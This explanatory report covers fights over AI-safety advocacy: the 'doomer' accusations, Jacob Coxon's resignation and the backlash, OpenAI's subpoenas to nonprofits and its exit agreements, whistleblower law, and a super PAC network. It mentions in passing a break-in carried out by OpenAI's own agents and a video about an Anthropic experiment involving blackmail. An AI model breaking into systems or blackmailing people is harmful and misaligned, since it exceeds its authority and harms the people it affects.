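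In October 2025, Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon separately suggested that some safety groups were acting in their own interest or that of billionaires behind the scenes. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that the groups called this an attempt to intimidate them. A month later, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said was funded by effective altruist billionaires, including Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX (Fortune, 2025).

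Sacks is right that AI safety has received a lot of money. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it over the past decade, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

His claim that this money caused the public's distrust is weaker. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that people rank human extinction lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. If the donors were trying to make Americans fear extinction, they had little success. The finding is more credible because it is awkward for the foundation.

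The labels also cover too many people. Someone can want companies to report accidents within 72 hours without believing the world is about to end, and the actors' union and Christian leaders who signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* did not become interested in AI through effective altruism. Many people inside the companies also have connections to effective altruism. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Greg Brockman reportedly organized a reading group for LessWrong, a website where many people first took advanced AI seriously.

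Some criticism of safety groups comes from people who want stricter rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Post that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would really hurt them. Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, said that money on both sides had polarized the field and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

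### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the backlash

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." His posts had 173 million views by September 25. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Ough reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for action within days.

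The backlash was almost as fast. The researcher Parker Thayer called the thread the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. He found that known "doomers" amplified it in the first minutes, and he thought it suspicious that the resignation came so close to the introduction of Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence. The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

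Thayer's evidence fits both an organized launch and an ordinary one. People who worry about AI follow others who worry about AI, so they would be the first to see and share a safety researcher's resignation. Lovely argues that no astroturf campaign could get 100 million views in a day. This is a good point about the scale of the reaction, but it doesn't rule out some organized help at the start.

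For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to search X for keywords, collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting criticism of AI safety. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", attacking the evaluator METR and arguing that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary.

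Johnston found that each line of attack predated Coxon's resignation but spiked immediately after it. Many of the most active accounts belonged to an overlapping group with ties to the industry or the White House, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, Alliance for the Future and the *All-In* podcast. Other frequent critics, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known industry ties. A few people on the left dismissed the warnings as industry hype.

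This shows that industry groups took a large part in the backlash. It doesn't show that they organized it, for three reasons:

- **Selection.** Johnston chose accounts because they repeated the attacks he was studying. His sample can show which of those accounts posted most, but not how much of all the criticism of Coxon came from the industry.
- **Timing.** If 50 unconnected critics read the thread on Tuesday and answered it on Wednesday, the graph would have the same spike as a campaign planned in a meeting. Amodei's essay on pacing AI, published soon afterward, gave them another reason to post about METR.
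- **The author's position.** Johnston runs a group that campaigns against the companies' conduct, and he says an anonymous account linked to the same political network had targeted him. This doesn't make his data wrong, but he had a stake in the answer.

The duplicated typing error in the chip-bill campaign is better evidence of coordination than anything in this analysis. Payments, shared drafts or instructions would be stronger evidence still. Most of the groups Johnston names were also posting under their own names, which is ordinary advocacy. He acknowledges that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism too. The evidence supports his conclusion that the charge of running a concerted campaign fits the accusers "just as much as it fits their targets".

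### The case that safety groups coordinate

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published the most detailed version of the opposite charge. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and an employees' open letter to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

Wang's account starts on July 21, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte each introduced an AI bill. On July 28, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter calling for a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organize it.

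Wang then describes personal and financial ties. Guidelight's Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, has had an Effective Altruism Forum account since 2015. Hedley was also a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Guidelight's Steven Adler donated to Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network. Anthropic is among the top sources of campaign money for both congressmen.

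Most of these facts don't support Wang's argument. The letter's organizers named both nonprofits, so the nonprofits' help was not secret. Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, after FTX had collapsed. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, so the donations listed under Anthropic's name must have come from its employees or a political committee. Obernolte is also unlikely to be part of a plot by safety advocates, since he co-wrote the House draft that would suspend state laws on AI development. And safety advocates probably didn't plan a break-in by OpenAI's own agents, though they could certainly have made quick use of it.

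Wang does have a point about how few people and funders the movement relies on. Five safety groups that ask a senator for the same rule may share a funder, and their staff may have known each other for ten years. The senator may not know this and may think the groups reached the same conclusion independently. Lawmakers should give requests from connected groups less weight than requests from unconnected ones, just as they should when three trade associations with the same members oppose a bill.

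### The same disclosure test for both sides

Safety groups also pay for influence on social media. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's YouTube science channel, SciShow, that got 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month, enough for 20 TikTok videos at the rate SM4 offered. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for experienced creators, requires 60% of their output during the program to be about AI's effects on society.

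Some of this content is sensational. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said at a Frame event that his video about an Anthropic experiment did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then got 10 million views. Critics can fairly object to the new title, but viewers knew whose video it was. ControlAI talks openly about its sponsorships, and Green has acknowledged the payment and described his other interviews on the subject as unsponsored. Some Frame fellows' viewers may not know about the 60% requirement, and the fellows should tell them.

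The table asks the same two questions about each side.

| Activity | Was the sponsor's role open? | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Fake X accounts | No | Build American AI, through a vendor |
| Videos about China | No | Build American AI and, by the agency's account, Vlasto |
| Acutus articles on AI | No | The site's operators and a vendor that Leading the Future says it dismissed |
| Child-safety coalition | In public filings, but not in most of the outreach | OpenAI |
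| Posts against two AI bills | No | Unknown |
| Sponsored YouTube videos | Yes | ControlAI |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Yes | The signatories, Encode and Guidelight |
| Public First Action's issue campaigns | The group's role, but not most of its donors | Public First Action |

By this test the industry's side has the worse record, mainly because of one funded group and its vendors. No comparable case of fake accounts or unlabeled scripts has emerged against the main safety groups, partly because Johnston, who uncovered most of the known cases, investigates the industry. When Build American AI advertises under its own name, it passes the test about as well as Public First Action does.

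Hidden messages have also appeared on the anti-industry side of the data center debate. In August 2026, X said that about 200 suspected Chinese accounts had been trying to turn Americans against data centers, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). They made up about 0.1% of the 200,000 suspect accounts X had identified. X had an interest in the finding because it belongs to the same company as xAI, which needs data centers. Nobody has tied the accounts to an American safety group, and 200 accounts can't explain why most Americans oppose data centers in their area.

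## Subpoenas and restrictive contracts

In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company. Until 2024 it also used exit agreements to stop former employees from criticizing it. Anthropic has acknowledged using similar but milder terms.

### How a party to a lawsuit can demand documents from outsiders

Before a federal trial, each side collects evidence in a process called discovery. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a lawyer for either side subpoena someone outside the case without asking a judge first. If that person ignores the subpoena, a judge can hold them in contempt.

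Subpoenaed documents must be relevant to a claim or defense in the case and valuable enough to justify the trouble of producing them. The sender must also "take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden". Judges must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes such a burden, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware explained in a dispute over subpoenas to some of Musk's advisers at Twitter. The First Amendment gives advocacy groups some extra protection. Since a 1958 Supreme Court case about the NAACP's membership lists, a party that wants the names of a group's supporters may have to show a stronger need for them if disclosure would discourage people from supporting the group.

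A small nonprofit has to put in time or pay legal fees to use these protections. If it complies, someone must search years of email and text messages and decide which ones the other side may see. If it objects in writing, usually within 14 days, it can withhold the documents until the other side gets a court order. Objecting is cheap unless the other side seeks that order. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that fighting OpenAI's subpoenas in court would cost about as much as complying with them (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

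### Why OpenAI was looking for Musk's allies

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and sued it in federal court in August 2024. He alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and he wanted to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. In February 2025 he offered to buy it for $97.4 billion. OpenAI filed counterclaims in April (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI had good reason to think Musk was recruiting allies. He had asked Mark Zuckerberg to help finance the bid, according to a court filing reported by Fortune (2025), but Meta did not join it. On July 9, according to Quartz, the court ruled that evidence about the bid was relevant to the case, which allowed OpenAI to seek more of it.

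Encode had also filed an amicus brief, which lets an outsider offer a court its views without becoming a party to the case. Encode supported some of Musk's arguments and said the restructuring was against the public interest. Delaware's attorney general also filed an amicus brief.

### The seven nonprofits

OpenAI subpoenaed groups that had opposed or questioned its restructuring, though only Encode is known to have filed a brief in Musk's case. Michael Page compared the demands on four of the groups in posts that thezvi reproduced, and Field describes two other groups. Page is a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, and he had worked with several of the four groups on a letter against the restructuring.

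| Nonprofit | What it had done | Known demands that went beyond Musk and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Filed a brief in Musk's case, worked on SB 53 | All funders, OpenAI's governance, SB 53 |
| The Midas Project | Published *The OpenAI Files*, organized an open letter | All funders, OpenAI's governance, possible investments in OpenAI |
| Ekō | Ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | All funders, OpenAI's governance |
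| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Campaigned against the restructuring | All funders, OpenAI's governance, SB 1047, AB 501 |
| San Francisco Foundation | Petitioned California's attorney general | OpenAI's governance and structure |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigned for limits on advanced AI | Unclear, though the institute called the subpoenas "quite broad" |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Opposed the restructuring | Unclear |

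AB 501 was a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two subpoenas in early August 2025, one for Encode and one for himself. Encode's went to its corporate address, and a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. At the time, California's legislature was still debating SB 53, which Encode had helped draft.

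OpenAI issued one 15-page subpoena to The Midas Project and another to Tyler Johnston, its founder and only employee. It hired an Oklahoma firm, Smoking Gun Investigations, to serve them. On August 19, Johnston was in California when his roommate in Oklahoma texted that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston received the subpoenas by email.

Process servers often deliver legal papers to people's homes, and Johnston wasn't there, so the visit to his home was less menacing than Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* makes it sound. But he had no legal department to deal with the subpoenas, and he said it was "a bit scary" that OpenAI had his address.

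### What the subpoenas cost the groups

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

Johnston also found a lawyer and learned that he did not have to hand over everything OpenAI wanted. His group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. When he later looked for legal insurance, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. He told Field that the subpoenas "kind of made us uninsurable".

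This is the most concrete harm reported. Johnston described it himself, and there is no sign that OpenAI expected it. But an uninsured group has to be more careful about what it publishes, because a single lawsuit could bankrupt it.

The demands also put the groups' sources at risk. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and Johnston held private information about people who had signed the open letter. If he had complied in full, OpenAI could have found out which former employees had spoken to him.

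### OpenAI's defense

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied publicly after Calvin described the subpoenas on X in October 2025. He said Encode had joined active litigation on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". Kwon called the subpoena a "routine step in litigation" and said a group without relevant information could simply say so.

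Kwon also said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its normal delivery service, that deputies often serve papers part-time, and that the server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. In a second post, he said that The Midas Project and other groups had run campaigns supporting Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about who was funding them.

Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI who later became its vice president of global policy, defended the subpoenas. She said the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She wanted to know whether their backers owned stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

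The suspicion that Musk was funding these groups was most reasonable for the Future of Life Institute, because he had funded its first grant program. OpenAI had much less reason to suspect the others. Ekō had already told OpenAI that more than 70% of its money came from small online donations, and it had paid for a Times Square billboard showing Musk in a crown (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*). The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Although OpenAI didn't have to believe these statements, it needed a reason to doubt them.

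Some of OpenAI's reasons were poor. It suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house had named the company after the street's former name. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that an OpenAI representative told nonprofits on a call that they were "funded by our competitors" and asked the competitors to "reveal themselves".

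Kwon also described The Midas Project as "suddenly newly formed". Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, so he founded it about five months before Musk's federal lawsuit. Musk had filed an earlier suit in state court in February 2024, and Kwon may have meant that one. Johnston had said that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

### The nine requests to Encode

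Kwon published OpenAI's nine requests so that people could judge their purpose for themselves. He said OpenAI was checking whether Musk had funded or coordinated with the group, and the table compares each request with that explanation.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Does it bear on Musk's role? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on Musk's part in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Documents on coordination with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Zuckerberg over OpenAI or the lawsuit | Mostly |
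| 3 | Messages exchanged with the same people and groups about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Mostly |
| 4 | Documents on money from Musk, direct or indirect | Yes |
| 5 | Every funder, with amounts and dates | Slightly |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No, except for one part |
| 8 | Documents on Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
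| 9 | All documents on any bid to buy OpenAI | Partly |

Requests 2 and 3 cover Meta because Musk had approached Zuckerberg. Request 9 is consistent with the July ruling, but a nonprofit with three full-time employees was unlikely to know much about a $97.4 billion takeover.

Request 5 could have revealed money that Musk had sent through another donor, but request 4 already covered indirect gifts. OpenAI might have wanted the full list to check Encode's answer to request 4. The list would also have given OpenAI the names of many donors who had nothing to do with Musk. Page pointed out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding.

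Requests 6 and 7 are the hardest to defend. Suppose an OpenAI employee had texted Calvin that the whistleblower section of SB 53 was too weak. Request 7 would have covered the text even if neither had ever mentioned Musk, and OpenAI would have learned who sent it. Request 6 would have covered a former employee's message about the restructuring in the same way.

Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard because the lawyers on each side then negotiate a narrower request. He said his critics were focusing on one word and ignoring hundreds of others. Lawyers do often ask for more than they expect to get. But request 7 mentions Musk only as an example of what it includes, so removing him would not narrow it. Request 8, which is also about advocacy, asks only about Musk's involvement. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have limited the request on SB 53 in the same way.

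The demand to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047 has the same problem. Musk had publicly endorsed the bill, which may link it to him, but that is a poor reason to ask for every document about a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier.

### Objections from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected on the day Calvin posted. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but said there was plenty of public material to fight him with. He warned that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to "put the little guy in our crosshairs".

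Two former insiders also criticized the subpoenas. Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after it failed to remove Sam Altman, praised some of the company's safety research but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew about the subpoenas. If he was right, a small group of executives and lawyers probably made the decision, and most employees had no chance to object until Calvin spoke out.

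### How the subpoenas and the lawsuit ended

Judges were already losing patience with both sides. In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk and OpenAI "have repeatedly over-litigated this case" (MLex, 2025, *OpenAI defenses in Musk lawsuit over nonprofit status narrowed by US judge*). On August 29, a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into Musk's bid and Meta's part in it for the time being (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Field quotes a judge complaining that month about how much discovery OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening".

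Calvin cited a magistrate judge's criticism to support his case. The criticism suggests that OpenAI asked for too much, but it did not settle whether the requests to Encode were lawful. Calvin's claim that OpenAI "had no legal right" to the information is right about some requests but too strong for others, such as the one about money from Musk.

Encode sent a written objection and handed over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon gave a similar account, saying Encode's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote. Johnston also did not hand over everything OpenAI had demanded. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October.

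On May 18, 2026, a jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. But Gonzalez Rogers said the evidence for it was so strong that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

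The jury based its decision on dates, so it never considered OpenAI's complaints about Musk's own conduct. Its verdict did not settle whether he had organized OpenAI's critics. OpenAI has not published any evidence that he paid for the campaigns by Encode or The Midas Project.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, meaning shares in the company's profits that they had already earned.

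For many employees this equity was worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign. He said he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million. A colleague with a similar stake would have risked losing as much by warning the public about a safety problem.

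Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, but that the threat should not have been in its documents. He wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents that made his denial harder to believe. Altman had signed papers that set up the company holding the equity and gave it the power to cancel employees' shares, though he may not have read every clause. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose the shares. OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign the agreement and resisted when they asked for more time to consult a lawyer.

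Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed the exit terms. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Achiam later called the episode OpenAI's most significant crisis, and said he had been reassured by how quickly people corrected the mistake. Kwon apologized for the exit terms in 2024 and defended the subpoenas in 2025.

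In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employee agreements. According to The Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing certain information to federal regulators, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

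### Anthropic and Meta

That summer, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked people to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed part of this. He said the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had begun removing them on June 1, two weeks after Piper's first article.

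McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. This matters because severance is usually extra money a company offers when someone leaves, while vested equity is pay the person has already earned. But a laid-off employee who needs the money may find severance hard to refuse. McCandlish acknowledged that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that some agreements had not made clear whether people could disclose them. He said anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

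Meta has enforced such a term. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir, because her severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause. Meta called the book false and defamatory. The case was mainly about Facebook's past conduct, not AI safety, but it shows that a company can use such a clause to restrict what a former employee says. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have enforced its terms against a critic.

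### What protects whistleblowers now

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about did not involve illegal acts. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that bar criticism over risks, to set up anonymous reporting channels, and not to punish employees who went public after those channels failed.

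SB 53 has met part of this request in California since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, even if the company has broken no law. Developers cannot use a contract to prevent these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update anyone who uses it on the investigation.

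Suppose managers at a large San Francisco lab skip a biological weapons test that the company's published safety framework requires.

- A safety researcher who reports this to the attorney general has protection under SB 53.
- A salesperson who learns about it probably does not, because safety is not part of the job. But breaking the published framework is itself a violation of SB 53, so California's general whistleblower law should protect a report of it to the authorities.
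- An employee who posts about it on X has no protection under SB 53, which does not cover disclosures to the public.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires an anonymous way to report dangers. The office that enforces the EU AI Act opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would protect people nationwide who report AI dangers, even if no law has been broken.

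Company policies go further than the law in some ways. Anthropic said in its October 2024 safety policy that it would not use non-disparagement terms that discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. The same month, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation and states that employees can go to regulators. In July 2025, a month before OpenAI subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute's president, the institute found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

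A company can rewrite its own policy more easily than a legislature can change a law, and an employee who relies on a policy may have to prove in court that it was binding.

### Intent to silence and the chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people say less because they fear the consequences, whether or not anyone intended to silence them. OpenAI could have sent the subpoenas only to learn about Musk and still frightened its critics, or it could have tried to frighten them and failed.

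The wording of the exit agreements is evidence of intent, since a non-disparagement clause has no purpose other than to prevent criticism. It remains unclear which executives understood that OpenAI was threatening pay people had already earned to get them to sign. There is also good evidence that the agreements had an effect. Kokotajlo had to give up a fortune to keep his freedom to speak, which most people would find hard. Eleven months after OpenAI withdrew the terms, twelve former employees asked to file a brief accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit roots. One of them called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). They might have spoken out under the old terms too, but they would have risked their shares.

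Intent is harder to establish for the subpoenas. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called them "100 percent intended to intimidate". The litigator Ray Seilie disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI could have demanded a full day of questioning under oath but asked only for documents. He thought OpenAI was sincerely looking for links to Musk. When Encode refused to comply, OpenAI did not take it to court. That doesn't settle the question of intent, because OpenAI might have gone to court either to harass Encode or to get information it badly needed.

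The timing doesn't settle the question. OpenAI served Calvin while legislators were debating SB 53, and served Johnston shortly before two attorneys general made their decisions about its restructuring. But the court had allowed discovery into Musk's bid in July, so OpenAI's lawyers also had an ordinary reason to send subpoenas in August.

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a third explanation, that OpenAI hired aggressive lawyers and did not supervise them. This could explain how the SB 53 request got into the subpoena, but not why Kwon defended it after reading it. That request and the one about governance show that OpenAI sought far more about its critics than it needed to investigate Musk. The requests don't prove that OpenAI wanted to silence its critics, because information about their allies and sources would have been useful to OpenAI even if the critics kept talking.

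The evidence of intent is stronger against X, which has now merged with xAI. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the suit and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". No judge has said anything similar about OpenAI's subpoenas.

The subpoenas did not silence the groups that spoke out about them. Encode kept campaigning, and SB 53 became law. The Midas Project later investigated industry-funded influence campaigns and accused OpenAI of breaking that law. The critics behind the letter against the restructuring were still publishing in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) reported "limited evidence" that OpenAI's nonprofit was trying to do its job of overseeing the company. That evidence included testimony from Musk's trial that the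 nonprofit's safety committee had delayed model releases.

But these critics chose to speak publicly, so they are the least likely to show a chilling effect. Johnston's trouble with insurers is evidence that criticism became harder, and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the subpoenas drew attention away from the restructuring. The people most likely to have gone quiet are former employees who considered talking to The Midas Project and then read that OpenAI had demanded the group's messages. Neither Johnston nor OpenAI can know how many such people there were.

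## OpenAI, Leading the Future and employee dissent

Current OpenAI employees have also objected to the company's political conduct. In 2026 their main complaint was Leading the Future, a super PAC network that OpenAI says is separate from the company. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, helped create the network, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, supplied about a third of its money. But nobody has shown that OpenAI itself funded or ran the network.

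### OpenAI's statement of June 1, 2026

On May 28, Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, posted on X that it supported an Illinois AI bill but worried that outside audits could become "politicized or ineffective". The same day, Brockman rejected claims that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future and said the money came from him and his wife, according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) four days later. The company said it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and had no political action committee funded by its employees. It said Brockman's support was personal and that the company neither directed the network nor had "visibility into their operations". It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

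The claim about super PACs matches the public filings, which list the Brockmans, but not OpenAI, as donors. Meta, by contrast, funds super PACs from its own accounts. The claim about campaigns is true only of candidates' campaigns, since OpenAI had sponsored a California ballot-measure committee earlier that year.

The claim about visibility is harder to assess. Brockman had said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the network's spending decisions, and Lehane had distanced OpenAI from the network's tactics. Both men could have learned about these from the news, but a donor who has given $25 million can usually find out more than the public.

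### Lehane's part in creating the network

In early 2025, Lehane, Brockman and Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz joined the first conversations about promoting industry-friendly policies, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by Obsolete. Transformer reported that Lehane then advised on creating Leading the Future, its two partisan super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles believe he also picked Josh Vlasto to co-lead the network. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked, which is weak evidence, but Lehane and Vlasto had worked closely on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network.

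OpenAI said Lehane gave advice while the super PAC was being set up in 2025 but "has no current involvement". Lehane told WIRED that he had given the network no feedback since it launched and had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

Andreessen Horowitz took part in the network from the start, and its founders gave twice as much as the Brockmans, so the evidence doesn't fully support the Tech Oversight Project's description of the network as Lehane's "brainchild". But advising on a network's structure is a form of support, which makes it hard to defend OpenAI's claim in May that it had given the network no support of any kind. The June 1 statement made a narrower claim, in the present tense, and did not mention Lehane, so employees who read only that statement would not have learned that the head of their policy team had helped set up the network.

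### The dispute over funding

On May 3, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, texted Transformer that "four separate entities" were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When Transformer later asked how Lehane and the network's leaders divided the work, Leamer replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" and that they dealt directly with Vlasto and Zac Moffat, who run Leading the Future.

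Both organizations denied this. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Outsiders can check only part of the denial. Build American AI is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so a gift from OpenAI could have stayed secret.

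The most likely explanation is that Leamer said "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. He told Transformer that Leading the Future funded his group, and Leading the Future's filings show contributions from the Brockmans. But this explains only the funding. If the funders did "have a say", then OpenAI's president had one, and Leamer, the head of Build American AI, thought of him as representing the company. Hunt's statement contradicts this, and no public record shows who made which decision.

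### Whether the network speaks for OpenAI

Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, while OpenAI praised the New York law he had co-written. An OpenAI employee who uses the pseudonym Roon wrote that the network and OpenAI's policy team had "entirely opposite views on certain issues".

Their positions have since moved closer together. Transformer points out that Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, and that Leading the Future later endorsed New York's RAISE Act. The network may have been following OpenAI's lead. But both bills had already passed their legislatures, so the network gave up little by endorsing them, and it kept spending money on candidates who opposed strict regulation, which was closer to what Andreessen Horowitz wanted.

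OpenAI distinguishes between itself and Leading the Future, but few people in Washington do. The policy strategist Dave Kasten wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. The headline of an Associated Press story, *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), blurred the line between company and political group on both sides. It also said that Anthropic had spent $10 million to rescue him, although Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections.

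Teddy Schleifer of the New York Times argues that a personal donation lets a company "have it both ways", because it can disown the gift or take credit for it. Brockman made this easier for OpenAI when he told WIRED in February that his political donations served the company's founding mission. He had also given $25 million to President Trump's super PAC in 2025.

Michael Page, the former OpenAI lawyer who compared the company's subpoenas, suggested asking whether the network would exist in its current form without Lehane and whether Lehane could shut it down. Lehane's early role makes it plausible that the network would look different without him. But he probably could not shut it down, because it kept going without the Brockmans' second $25 million and had other large donors.

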